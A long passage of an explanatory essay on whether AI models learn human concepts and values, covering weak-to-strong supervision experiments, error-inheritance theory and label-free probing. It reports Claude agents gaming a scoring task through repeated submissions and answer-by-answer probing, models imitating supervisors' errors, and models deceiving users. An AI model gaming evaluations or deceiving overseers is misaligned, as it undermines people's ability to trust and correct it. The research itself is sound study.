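Another participant expects powerful AIs to converge on concepts that differ from human ones, because making fewer errors than people requires a different picture of the world. Such an AI would understand people the way an adult understands a four-year-old who thinks governments do bad things because there are Evil people in them. The adult can follow the child's theory and predict what the child will say, but would not use the theory to plan anything. If this is right, finding the same concepts in many AI systems does not prove that people share them.

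### A predictor that uses only physics

The extreme case in this debate is an AI that models the whole world as quantum fields and would not need concepts such as "person" or "answer". It could hold a conversation by calculating the effects of each sound its loudspeaker might make, then choosing the sounds that lead to the outcome it is optimising for. It could pass an exam by modelling the grader as a physical object and predicting which answers the grader would mark correct.

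One participant objects that this AI could still give good moral advice, since it could simulate a wise philosopher and report what the philosopher says. But training it to do so is difficult. Training rewards the AI when its output matches the philosopher's recorded judgements, but other physical quantities match them equally well, such as the sound waves in one part of the room or the contents of the computer memory that stores the text. When the philosopher leaves and someone wipes the memory, these quantities no longer agree, and nothing in the training determines which one the AI will follow. Testing the AI on held-out data from the same source would not reveal the problem. Similarly, with the human simulator, two rules agree on every case that people can check.

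The objector was not persuaded. He argued that people could stay involved after training, and that a developer would have a strong incentive to fix an AI that went wrong whenever it met new data, because the failures would cost the developer money. He also thought the problem came more from the AI's near-omniscience than from its alien concepts. That seems right about the example, which depends on an AI that can track every wire and air molecule in the room.

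Nobody in the discussion expects anyone to build such a machine, and Wentworth said he was playing devil's advocate. A real network has limited capacity, and one trained on text must constantly convert what it computes into human language, which favours concepts that convert easily. The example still shows that good prediction does not strictly require human concepts. In the formula above, a learner with unlimited capacity gains nothing by replacing X with f(X). It is uncertain how far this applies to AIs with far more capacity than a person but far too little to simulate physics.

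### Values that only modern data contains

Another objection is that a learner would find human values in data about modern people, but not in data about animals, medieval people or the universe in general. Concepts that emerge with a new layer of complexity are hard to predict from the layer below. Nobody could predict viruses from geology, or easily have predicted luxury or romantic love from life before humans. On this view, an AI would be a further layer. Its goals would mix concepts from its data with others that formed during training, and might be unrecognisable. Similarly, humans evolved under pressure to reproduce, but most do not try to have as many children as possible.

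The usual reply is that developers control an AI's training data far more closely than evolution controlled what humans learned. People also take most of their values from their culture, and an AI trained on human writing could do the same.

Under this objection, language models would still be expected to represent human values, since modern people wrote most of what they learn from. The objection is stronger against AIs that learn mainly from simulated environments, and against the hope that a concept learned from present-day life will extend correctly to situations nobody has faced. The claim about unrecognisable goals is separate, because an AI could represent human values perfectly and still have such goals.

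### Predicting a score and pursuing it

Let V̂(x) be a model's estimate of how good people would consider an outcome x. The model can use this estimate in two ways:

predicting: report V̂(x)

pursuing: choose the action whose outcome has the highest V̂

A model could know what people want without sharing their goals, just as a con artist can accurately estimate what a victim wants and use that to rob them. Beliefs and goals also differ in how they get corrected. If a model predicts people badly, their behaviour will expose the error, but a model with the wrong goal may never encounter anything that contradicts it.

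Most of the debate over what language models have shown about this question goes back to Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). MIRI's researchers had long used stories in which a powerful servant carries out a wish badly. In one of Yudkowsky's, a man asks for his mother to be far away from a burning building but doesn't mention that he wants her alive and unhurt. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares of MIRI used the Disney film in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go.

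Barnett attributes two beliefs to MIRI: that it would be hard to specify a function that scores outcomes as people would, and that it would also be hard to make an AI maximise that function. He says at the start of his post that he is not claiming MIRI expected AI to misunderstand people. In his view, GPT-4 had come close to supplying the function, because anyone could describe an outcome, ask whether it was good, and get an answer about as sensible as an ordinary person's. By his standard, an AI that understood values but lied or stayed silent would not have been enough. He did not argue that GPT-4 cared about human values.

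Yudkowsky replied that since 1996 he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would give a thumbs-up. He said the complexity of human values matters because it makes them hard to get into an AI's preferences. He compared progress on prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. Barnett answered that he had not made the claim Yudkowsky was rebutting.

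Barnett has a good case about the history. Mickey's broom floods the room because its objective leaves out most of what Mickey cares about, which is a failure to specify the goal. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early.

It is less clear whether this makes alignment easier. Barnett argues that a goal no longer has to spell out human values, because it can refer to the function. One critic responded that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is also a short instruction, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. Others pointed out that a stranger on the phone would be slow and lack context, whereas a language model's judgement could be part of the system that acts. This difference matters only if the judgement governs the system's actions.

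Another reply is that a better model of the world makes every goal easier to specify, including the wrong ones. The difference in difficulty between specifying human values and specifying other goals affects which goal a model learns in training, and that difference does not necessarily shrink. Christiano's figures of 1,000 bits for imitation and 10,000 for honesty illustrate this.

GPT-4 showed that a model far short of superintelligence can represent everyday moral judgement in a form that people can consult. But Barnett's standard was agreement with ordinary people, which a human simulator would also meet, so GPT-4's answers cannot show whether it represented what is good for people or only what people would call good. They also do not show that the function would stay accurate under optimisation. An AI that searches millions of plans for the highest V̂ will tend to find plans that V̂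 overrates.

A year later Barnett restated his argument in terms of how models behave. He wrote that language models usually do what users mean and do not take instructions to the destructive extremes imagined in older thought experiments. This behaviour is better evidence about a model's goals than its answers to ethical questions are. But most of the evidence comes from tasks whose results users can judge for themselves, and on those tasks a model that aimed only at users' approval would behave in much the same way.

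### Later positions and possible tests

Optimists have since gone further than Barnett. *Alignment will happen by default* (November 2025) says that intent alignment is "basically happening". It observes that developers keep applying more reinforcement learning and the models remain nice and somewhat naive. Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* (April 2026) accepts in the abstract philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal, but calls it misleading for the AI systems people are building. *Alignment is proven tractable* (2026) says that conveying human intentions and preferences to a computer was impossible ten years ago and is possible now. That claim is hard to deny, but it is mostly about whether models can represent those intentions and preferences.

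The AI safety researcher known as davidad makes the boldest version of this claim. In a 2026 conversation published as *Dialogue*, he says that at some point between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, leading models went beyond mirroring human values and grasped a natural abstraction of what it means to be good. He thinks the most efficient way to become strategically capable is to learn nearly all human concepts and make them more coherent. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, he recalls writing 14 years earlier that he was not worried about AI because minds have a natural attractor towards good values. He later retracted that comment but is now tempted to reinstate it.

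Davidad's opponent in the dialogue denies that humans or language models have found any such abstraction, and says that models give contradictory answers to moral questions depending on the prompt. Davidad agrees that models often try to deceive their users, but says that question-and-answer benchmarks do not capture the abstraction at all. He says his confidence came back largely through talking to models about the abstraction. That is weak evidence, since a model that was good at working out what he found convincing could have had the same effect.

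Yudkowsky and Soares restated the pessimistic case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which predicts that current methods will produce AIs with a tangle of strange drives. Joe Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* questions whether such strangeness would be fatal. Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, would rely on AIs that refuse to seize power or escape control, whatever future they would prefer. This refusal need not rest on human concepts and only has to hold in the dangerous situations that an AI actually encounters. If he is right, AI could be safe even if the natural abstraction hypothesis is false.

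Sensible answers to everyday moral questions do not distinguish these positions, since both sides expect them. Yudkowsky's milder view can be tested, because it implies that human and AI concepts should match best for physical things, less well for actions and worst for reflective matters. A model's concept of consent should therefore be further from the human one than its concept of a tree. If both were equally close, and remained so as models improved, that would count against him. The learning-theory argument can also be tested. If it is right, a pretrained model should need far fewer labels to learn a value that people share than to learn an arbitrary rule of similar complexity. The strongest evidence for natural abstraction would come from AIs that had learned little or nothing from human writing.

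Recognisable features inside a model are weaker evidence than they seem. In 2024, a commenter on Wentworth's post argued that Anthropic and OpenAI had nearly settled the matter, because they had used sparse autoencoders to split models' activations into separate features and found mostly familiar concepts. The OpenAI study's first author disagreed. His team had found a neuron in GPT-2 that seemed to respond to the word "stop", but it did not respond to most uses of the word, only to phrases like "don't stop". Another reply noted that 16 million features reconstructed GPT-4's activations only well enough for it to perform like a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power.

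Knowing exactly which concepts a model has would still leave much of Yudkowsky's worry unresolved. In his reply to Wentworth, he guessed that more of their disagreement was about whether current training can reliably make an AI pursue any chosen goal, even when the AI has a suitable concept of it. Wentworth answered that they hardly disagree about this, because he does not expect such training to work either. One of Wentworth's hopes is that researchers will find the process inside an AI that searches for plans and aim it directly at a concept the AI already has.

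## Experiments that train strong models on weak supervisors' labels

Wentworth hopes that developers will be able to aim an AI's planning at a concept inside it, but nobody can do this yet. Developers can train a model on a supervisor's partly wrong labels and see whether it learns the concept behind them or the supervisor's flawed version of it. Burns and colleagues did this with models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest. All were base models, trained to predict text but not to act as assistants.

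The team converted 22 public language datasets, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, into yes-or-no questions. They also used chess puzzles, in which the model had to find the best move, and reward modelling, in which it had to predict which of two chatbot replies a human labeller preferred.

Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every combination of model sizes. On the language tasks, GPT-4 trained with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half of the performance gap. In chess, students recovered over 40% of the gap when the two models were close in size, but almost none of it with the smallest supervisors. Some chess students did worse than the same model with no extra training. In reward modelling, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

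The poor result in reward modelling is some evidence against the idea that these models had salient representations of human behaviour. The "correct" labels in that task are human choices, so if pretraining on human writing had given GPT-4 a ready-made representation of which replies people prefer, a weak signal should have been enough to bring it out. Perhaps the preferences of paid labellers are too narrow to learn from ordinary text. In support of this, PGR rose by 10–20 percentage points when Burns and colleagues first trained the student to predict the text of the replies, without labels for which ones people had preferred. They think this made the task more salient, though they note some replies came from people or stronger models and may have leaked information.

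### Training a student to trust itself

The simplest training method pulls the student towards the supervisor's label every time, right or wrong. Burns and colleagues also tried a "confidence loss", which gives some weight to the student's own opinion:

L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂(x))

Here f(x) is the probability the student assigns to "yes", f_w(x) is the supervisor's probability, and f̂(x) is the student's probability rounded to 0 or 1. CE, the cross-entropy, measures how badly the student's probability fits a target. The weight α starts at 0 and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The team set the rounding cut-off so that half of the answers in each batch became "yes". This method works only if one knows roughly how common each answer should be.

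Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8. Ordinary training would lower the student's probability towards 0.3. With α = 0.75 and a cut-off below 0.8, the target becomes 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student still answers "yes", with slightly more confidence.

This raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, but it made smaller students slightly worse. A chain of models, each supervising a slightly larger one, improved results on chess but helped little on the language tasks and not at all in reward modelling.

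The confidence loss strengthens whichever answers the student already leans towards, whether or not they are true, so it helps when the student leans towards the truth. If the student leaned towards predicting its supervisor, the loss would push it further towards the supervisor's answers, including the wrong ones.

### How much the students copied

The students picked up some of their supervisors' mistakes. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy, measured against the correct labels, often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. Stopping at the best point instead of training to the end would have raised PGR by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks and about 5 in reward modelling. This isn't possible in practice, because finding that point requires correct labels. The pattern fits the earlier argument that every additional label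 with a predictable error favours imitation.

Agreement between student and supervisor gives a more direct measure. Suppose a supervisor gets 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. A perfect student would agree with it on exactly those 70, so a student that agrees on 80 must share at least 10 of its 30 mistakes. With ordinary training, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, on all three kinds of task and at all model sizes. The confidence loss reduced agreement, mainly on the questions the supervisor got wrong.

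Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones. This is surprising because training rewarded copying and the larger students had more capacity for it. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited data. Larger models may also represent the right answer more saliently, which would make it harder to train them to give a wrong one.

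These explanations lead to different predictions about superhuman models. If size makes the truth more salient to a model, the trend should continue with human supervisors. If the larger students copied less because small language models were unfamiliar to them, the trend could reverse with human supervisors, since a model gets better at predicting people as it gets better at predicting their writing. We cannot tell from the OpenAI experiments which explanation is right, because the students had almost no practice at predicting their supervisors.

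A strong model that copies its weak supervisor's errors may still represent the truth. Burns and colleagues trained the model on the weak labels and then fitted linear probes with correct labels. The probes averaged 78%, up from 72% on the original model, which closes 60% of the gap to the 82% from full retraining. They were also clearly more accurate than the model's own answers after training on weak labels alone. So training on the weak labels made the truth easier to read from the activations. It may also have made the supervisor's opinion easier to read, and fitting the better probes still required correct labels.

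The largest models could do many of the language tasks nearly as well from five examples in the prompt as after full training, which supports the suspicion that their pretraining data included similar questions. The image experiment avoids this problem because DINO was pretrained without labels and so had no reason to learn the names of objects. That makes it a harder test than the language tasks. But DINO also had no reason to represent AlexNet's mistakes, so the experiment is no more realistic as a test of whether a strong model will copy its supervisor's errors.

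### Making the supervisor easy to imitate

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues tested the effect of making the supervisor easier to imitate. In the simplest version, they recorded a mid-sized model's activations on a set of science questions. The supervisor was a linear probe that used only the first k numbers in each activation, while the student was a probe that could use all of them. The student could therefore reproduce the supervisor exactly by ignoring the remaining numbers. After training on 10,000 questions, the supervisor labelled 13,000 more for the student to train on.

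Students in this set-up barely improved on their supervisors, and agreed with the supervisors' labels much more often than those labels were correct. The team then took correct labels and flipped enough of them at random to match the supervisor's error rate. Students trained on these were far more accurate than the labels. The team also randomly flipped some of the labels from a supervisor that used 300 numbers. The student ended up about as accurate as that supervisor was before the flips. It reproduced the errors it could learn but not the random ones, as in the earlier example of markers who make random slips but always miss timing flaws.

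The same thing happened with full language models. The team made several sets of labels with the same number of errors but placed the errors differently: at random, on the longest questions, on the shortest, or on those where a model trained on correct labels was most or least confident. PGR varied greatly between the sets. Students started copying errors on the longest questions much sooner than they copied a real supervisor's errors. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training.

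In the most extreme test, the team added a sentence to every prompt. In this sentence, someone says whether they think the answer is correct, always matching the supervisor's label, and asks what the model thinks. The student could imitate its supervisor by repeating one word. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046, although the loss still helped on several tasks.

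This is the closest anyone has come to testing the OpenAI sentence directly. Neither training method gave reliable protection when imitation was trivial, which shows that the good results on the original tasks depended on imitation being difficult.

Imitating people would be harder than in this experiment, because the prompt won't contain the rater's verdict. A model that checks code would have to read the program and predict which flaws a rater would notice. How hard that is compared with finding the flaws depends on the model, but the experiment made imitation almost effortless. The prompt also revealed random errors, such as a rater pressing the wrong button, when even a perfect model of the rater could predict only how often these happen. For both reasons, 0.002 is probably too pessimistic a forecast for human supervision. However, developers would find it much harder to remove a model's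 knowledge of people than to delete a sentence from a prompt.

Another approach is to avoid wrong labels by labelling only the easy cases, as *Eliciting latent knowledge* proposes for the vault. Burns and colleagues tried this on chess, training models on the correct moves for puzzles rated below a cut-off between 800 and 1300. The models improved on puzzles somewhat harder than those in training, often up to a rating of 1500 or more. On puzzles rated 2000 or higher, they did no better than without this training, and sometimes slightly worse. Results on language tasks were better, but GPT-4 had rated the difficulty of those questions and tended to rate long ones as hard even when they were easy. Training on correct labels for easy cases may therefore improve a model on those cases without getting it to use everything it has learned about hard ones.

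### Which errors a student inherits

Theorists have since worked out why some errors pass to the student and others do not. Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, treat training as fitting a weighted sum to a model's fixed internal features. Let y be the list of n correct labels. P_w is an operation that keeps the part of y that the supervisor can express with its main features, and P_s does the same for the student. The average squared difference between a student trained on weak labels and one trained on correct labels is then approximately

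‖P_s (I − P_w) y‖² / n

The term (I − P_w) y is the part of y that the supervisor fails to capture, and P_s keeps the portion of it that the student's main features can represent. The student therefore reproduces a supervisor's error only if those features can represent it.

In the paper's example, the correct label y is a random number with an average square of 1. The supervisor's input is only a noisy version of y, √0.6 · y + √0.4 · ζ, where ζ is unrelated noise. Its best prediction of y is 0.6y + √0.24 · ζ, so its average squared error is 0.4² + 0.24 = 0.40. The student's main feature is y itself. The student cannot represent ζ in a way that generalises to new data, so it inherits only the 0.4² part of the error, which is 0.16. It does so even though it has enough minor features to memorise the supervisor's labels almost perfectly during training.

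The example also gives a precise version of imitation saliency. Suppose the student has a second main feature that tracks ζ, which misleads the supervisor. The student can then express all of the supervisor's error, so the formula gives 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40, which is no improvement on the supervisor. The student still represents the truth perfectly, and does worse only because it also represents ζ.

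Xue and colleagues checked their formula on 150 small transformers that supervised a larger one at predicting properties of molecules, and on 52 language models. A measure based on the formula predicted well which supervisors would produce better students, and it didn't need correct labels. However, they had to set four adjustable numbers. The students also had no special knowledge of their supervisors from pretraining. The measure requires the supervisor's activations, so nobody could calculate it for a human rater.

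The same obstacle applies to *Trust Functions* (2026), which proposes using the supervisor's activations to predict which of its labels are correct and training the student only on those. Burns and colleagues had tried a cruder filter, keeping only the labels the supervisor was most confident about. It helped when about 60% of labels were correct, but not when 70–80% were. People can say how confident they are, but they are often confident about their predictable mistakes.

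*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies supervisors whose mistakes come from features that correlate with the right answer in their training data but not elsewhere. It separates the errors these features cause from those caused by random noise in the labels. The student picks up fewer dimensions of the misleading features from its supervisor when the two models encode those features less similarly.

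Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to a supervisor's value. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give two cases in which the supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student ends up with an error of 3 in one case and 6 in the other. The difference is whether the largest errors lie in a direction that the student can represent. For a single supervisor and a student that learns by projecting labels onto its own features, the student's advantage over its supervisor is

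gain = ‖Qe‖² − A

where e is the supervisor's error, Qe is the part of it that the student cannot represent, and A is the error that the student would make even with correct labels. If the student can represent every error that its supervisor makes, the first term is zero and training on the labels cannot give it an advantage.

Unlabelled data cannot show whether a student is more accurate than its supervisor. Li and Cai construct two possible worlds with the same supervisors, student and unlabelled examples, but different correct answers. In one, the student's error is 1 higher than a particular supervisor's, and in the other it is 3 lower. A limited number of correct labels can resolve the question, but comparing several supervisors cannot, because their disagreements show only how their errors differ and not which errors they all share. For example, hiring more markers would not reveal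 timing flaws that every marker misses.

All of this theory assumes that the student learns by adjusting weights on fixed features. Large models usually change their features during training, as the rise in probe accuracy from 72% to 78% illustrates, so the formulas are only a guide to what happens.

### Different errors and predictable errors

Part of the same pattern appears in ordinary language models. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far two models' mistakes overlap. Some overlap happens by chance: if two unrelated models are each right 90% of the time, both will be right or both wrong on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. The measure therefore takes the observed agreement and subtracts what chance would produce:

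κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

If those two models agreed on 91% of questions, κ would be 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5. Goel and colleagues use a version that also accounts for the models' probabilities and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

They trained 12 pairs of models on 15 of the OpenAI language tasks, using the confidence loss. Students gained more when their mistakes had less in common with the supervisor's, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Much of this correlation arose because dissimilar pairs also tended to differ more in accuracy. After controlling for the difference in accuracy, the correlation was −0.35, which was still statistically significant.

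On average, students started at 75.1% accuracy and finished at 82.5% after learning from supervisors that were 79.2% accurate. Correct labels would have brought them to 86.3%. By these averages, the students recovered (82.5 − 79.2) / (86.3 − 79.2), or about 46%, of the gap between their supervisors' accuracy and what they would have reached with correct labels.

Goel and colleagues then examined the questions where the supervisor disagreed with a strong model trained on correct labels. When only the strong model was right, the student answered correctly 71.9% of the time, which they attribute to elicitation. When only the supervisor was right, the student answered correctly 42.2% of the time, which they attribute to knowledge gained from the supervisor. Copying the supervisor would also produce these correct answers, so it is hard to tell whether the student gained knowledge or just imitated.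 Copying would also explain many of the student's errors in the first group, where it repeated the supervisor's wrong answer 28.1% of the time.

A superhuman model would share few of people's mistakes, but that doesn't necessarily make people excellent supervisors for it. κ compares the answers that two models give, not their ability to predict each other. A maths teacher makes few of the mistakes that pupils make, yet can predict many of them. A superhuman model could similarly predict people's mistakes, and so learn to give their answers despite its low similarity to them. In the experiments by Goel and colleagues, the students had no particular practice at predicting their supervisors, so students that were less similar to their supervisors probably also had more difficulty imitating them.

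Among 130 language models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. This result is more worrying for plans that use AI models as supervisors. If the trend continues, a strong AI supervisor will make fewer errors for a student to correct, but the student will be more likely to share those that remain.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

By far the highest PGR on a task of this kind comes from work by AI agents. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of the company's model Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a student on a weak supervisor's labels. Each had its own workspace and a vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools, and they shared results on a forum. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with four billion.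 The main task was to judge which of two chat replies was better.

Two human researchers spent seven days adjusting four established methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The Claude agents reached 0.97 after another five days, at a cost of about $18,000. But they could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and they used this in ways nobody had planned. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that agents trained many versions of a model from different random starting points and kept the one with the best score. Some changed one answer at a time and used the score to work out whether it was right. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified entries that gamed the task, but a score on data that guided the search will still be somewhat too high.

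Results on new tasks are better evidence. The agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.94 in judging answers to maths problems and 0.47 in judging code, the latter about twice the human result. Another method reached 0.75 on maths but made performance on code worse, because it relied on the student's initial judgements, which were much less accurate for code.

Many of the methods took most of their information from the student. One that scored 0.93 began with contrast-consistent search, Burns's earlier technique for finding a truth-like feature without labels. It used the supervisor's labels to decide which end of the feature meant "better", then gave more weight to labels that agreed with the feature. Later it rewarded the student for preferring the same reply when their order changed.

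Another method, which scored 0.78, estimated how often the supervisor was wrong in different circumstances and combined this with the student's own prediction. For example, suppose the student gives reply A an 80% chance of being better, but the supervisor chooses B. If the supervisor chooses B in 70% of cases where B is better and in 40% of cases where A is better, the odds in favour of A are (0.8 × 0.4) : (0.2 × 0.7), or 0.32 : 0.14. The corrected label still favours A, with a probability of about 70%. This method is similar to Lang and Forré's proposal to model evaluators' beliefs, but simpler. Ordinary training rewards a student for using knowledge of the supervisor's mistakes to reproduce them, but this method uses that knowledge to correct them.

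The 0.78 method is also the one the team tried at production scale, on Claude Sonnet 4. It improved the score by half a percentage point, which is within the noise. Anthropic called this the agents' most effective method in its announcement, but Wen and colleagues report that the best one scored 0.97, so the result is little evidence about how the best method would perform at that scale. The 0.78 method relies on the student's own judgement, and they think the base model's preferences between replies were not salient enough to correct the labels. They think a better way of eliciting those preferences might have worked.

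Qwen3's training text may well have included writing by earlier chatbots, but it probably didn't teach the model which replies a tiny chatbot would prefer. The agents therefore solved the version of the problem in which the supervisor is hard to imitate. Nobody has tried the agents' best method on the OpenAI test in which the prompt includes the supervisor's answer.

### Supervisors with known biases, and people as the source

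A few experiments give the supervisor a bias that the student can easily learn. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* by Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), a language model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. It earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer and s points for accepting one, where s varied between 0.5 and 1.5 and represented how easily the imaginary evaluator was swayed. The model accepted wrong answers in 47.4% of all cases before training and 47.9% after ordinary training. This small change is unsurprising if s averages about 1, because accepting a wrong answer then earns about as many points on average as rejecting it.

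The researchers then added a description of the evaluator to each prompt, so that the model could tell whether s was high or low. After training, they told the model that the evaluator could not be swayed at all, a value of s it had never seen. It now accepted wrong answers in 21.6% of cases, averaged over nine training runs. Six of the runs worked well and three failed.

Harris and colleagues found a similar but weaker effect with political bias. They trained a model on articles with progressive or conservative slants and labelled each slant in the prompt. When they later asked the model for unbiased writing, its output was even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without the labels. The figure was 82.0% before training on any slanted articles, so the labels prevented only part of the decline.

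These results suggest that a model can separate the task from the evaluator's bias if the prompt identifies the bias. In the addition task, though, the model had already been trained on cases where honest answers received more reward than agreement, which happened whenever s was below 1. The method also requires someone who can describe the bias, which people who all overlook the same flaw cannot do. The evaluators in both experiments were artificial, and humans can easily check one-digit sums.

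The imperfect source is human in *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), which trained a model solely to predict the moves in records of human chess games. The model sometimes played better than every player in the data. The paper proves that this can happen when the model samples at a low temperature, which means that it nearly always plays the move to which it assigns the highest probability instead of choosing moves in proportion to their probabilities.

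If four of ten players find the best move in a position and the other six each make a different mistake, the best move is also the most likely one. A model that always plays the most likely move will then beat most of the people it learned from. But if those six players all make the same mistake, the model will make it every time. Imitating a crowd can therefore remove errors that differ between people, but it keeps the ones that most of them share.

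None of the experiments described here uses human labels to train a model much better than the labellers. Burns and colleagues suggested having eight- or nine-year-olds supervise a strong model. This would test the effect of human errors directly, and adults could still check the answers. They also conjectured that if two student models were equally good at a task, the one better at imitating its supervisor would generalise worse. Researchers could test this by training one of two copies of a model to predict thousands of the supervisor's past judgements on other tasks, then training both copies on the same weak labels. If the copy that had learned to predict its supervisor recovered much less of the gap, today's encouraging results would be a poor guide to how superhuman models will learn from people.

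## Experiments that elicit a concept without labels

When a student learns from a supervisor's labels, its answers depend on both the labels and the concepts that were already salient to it. Researchers can separate the two influences by removing the labels. A method that searches the model for a concept will then find the most salient one. In the Bayesian formula that weighs imitation against truth, the ratio of how well each fits the labels becomes 1, leaving only the model's prior leaning. The search could still find a human simulator, since a model may represent what people believe even if nobody trains it on their labels.

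### Contrast-consistent search

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) searched for the truth without labels by using the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Burns's argument that models contain only a few truth-like features is based on this method.

The team turned each question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and recorded a model's activations for both. The most obvious difference between the two is the last word. To remove it, they subtracted the average activation of all the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement, and did the same for "No". They then trained a linear probe to turn activations into a probability p that a statement is true, by minimising the sum of two terms:

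consistency = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]²

confidence = [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would satisfy it, so the confidence term adds a penalty, which is 0.25 per question for such a probe. A probe that outputs 0.9 for "yes" and 0.2 for "no" has a much lower total loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Neither term determines whether a high output means "true" or "false", so the team reported whichever choice gave the higher accuracy.

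The probes averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for probes trained on correct labels. The team also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This lowered the accuracy of one model's direct answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe stayed above 82%. However, correctly answered questions affected the models in much the same way, so the prompts may have been confusing because they were unusual rather than misleading.

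Burns, Ye and their co-authors concluded that truth is a salient feature. Their search sometimes worked with a single pair of statements. A simpler method worked almost as well, reaching 70.1% accuracy. It takes the difference between the two activations in each pair and uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which these differences vary most. PCA could also be used to measure a concept's salience, as the share of the variation in a model's activations that the concept accounts for.

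### Other features that pass the same test

A year later, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) proved that a probe can minimise both terms without detecting the truth. The proof works for any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. A probe can output p(yes) = 1 and p(no) = 0 for questions with this property, and the reverse for all others. The two probabilities then always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so both terms are zero, and even a probe that detects the truth cannot do better.

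This proof shows that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe could express them or that training would find them. Both depend on which features are prominent in the activations, so Farquhar and colleagues added features to the text to see what training would find. In one experiment, they gave a model film reviews to classify as positive or negative and randomly added either "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing, and many of the probes identified the added word every time.

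A more realistic version added a character's opinion of the review, either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", again chosen at random. Contrast-consistent search, PCA and a clustering method all predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's tone. A model trained to follow instructions was more resistant, but gave similar results once Alice had repeated her view several times.

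Farquhar and colleagues point out a simpler explanation for this result than that the search found a human simulator. Each prompt ended with "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative". The probe may only have detected whether the last word matched the word in Alice's opinion, which requires no understanding of what Alice believes.

Another experiment avoids this problem because Alice never states her opinion on the question. The model had to identify the topic of a text. The prompt showed Alice answering correctly, except that she refused to answer "company" when that was the topic because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the probes from contrast-consistent search gave Alice's wrong answer and the rest mostly gave the right one, though the probes differed only in their random starting values. Contrast-consistent search could apparently find the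 truth and Alice's likely answer about equally easily. PCA and clustering usually gave the right answer. The instruction-trained model did not show the effect of Alice's opinion.

Farquhar and colleagues expect stricter consistency tests to have the same weakness, because a person's beliefs are also largely consistent. They reject Burns's view that truth-like features are few enough to list. One attempted fix, *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), removes prominent distractions before the search, but the most salient feature left may still not be knowledge.

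### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

A model may represent the truth internally even if an unaided search can't reliably find it. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested whether the truth could still be read from a model's internal state while the model was giving someone else's wrong answer. They trained 96 models, one for each combination of eight base models and twelve sets of questions. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to follow a mistaken rule when it mentioned Bob. For example, Bob thinks that the largest city in a region is always its capital, and he accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

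The researchers then trained probes on Alice's prompts, using correct labels, and applied them to Bob's. The labels on Alice's prompts fit both the truth and the answer the model is about to give, but these differ on Bob's prompts. There, the best kind of probe mostly followed the truth, recovering 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance.

A harder test used only the easiest quarter of Alice's questions for training and the hardest quarter of Bob's for testing. The score was the chance that a probe would rank a random true statement above a random false one. The best probe scored 0.79, compared with 0.87 for probes trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts and 0.53 for probes trained to predict Bob's answers. It recovered about three quarters of the gap between 0.53 and 0.87. Probes on the models' middle layers worked best, while those on later layers sometimes followed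 the model's output.

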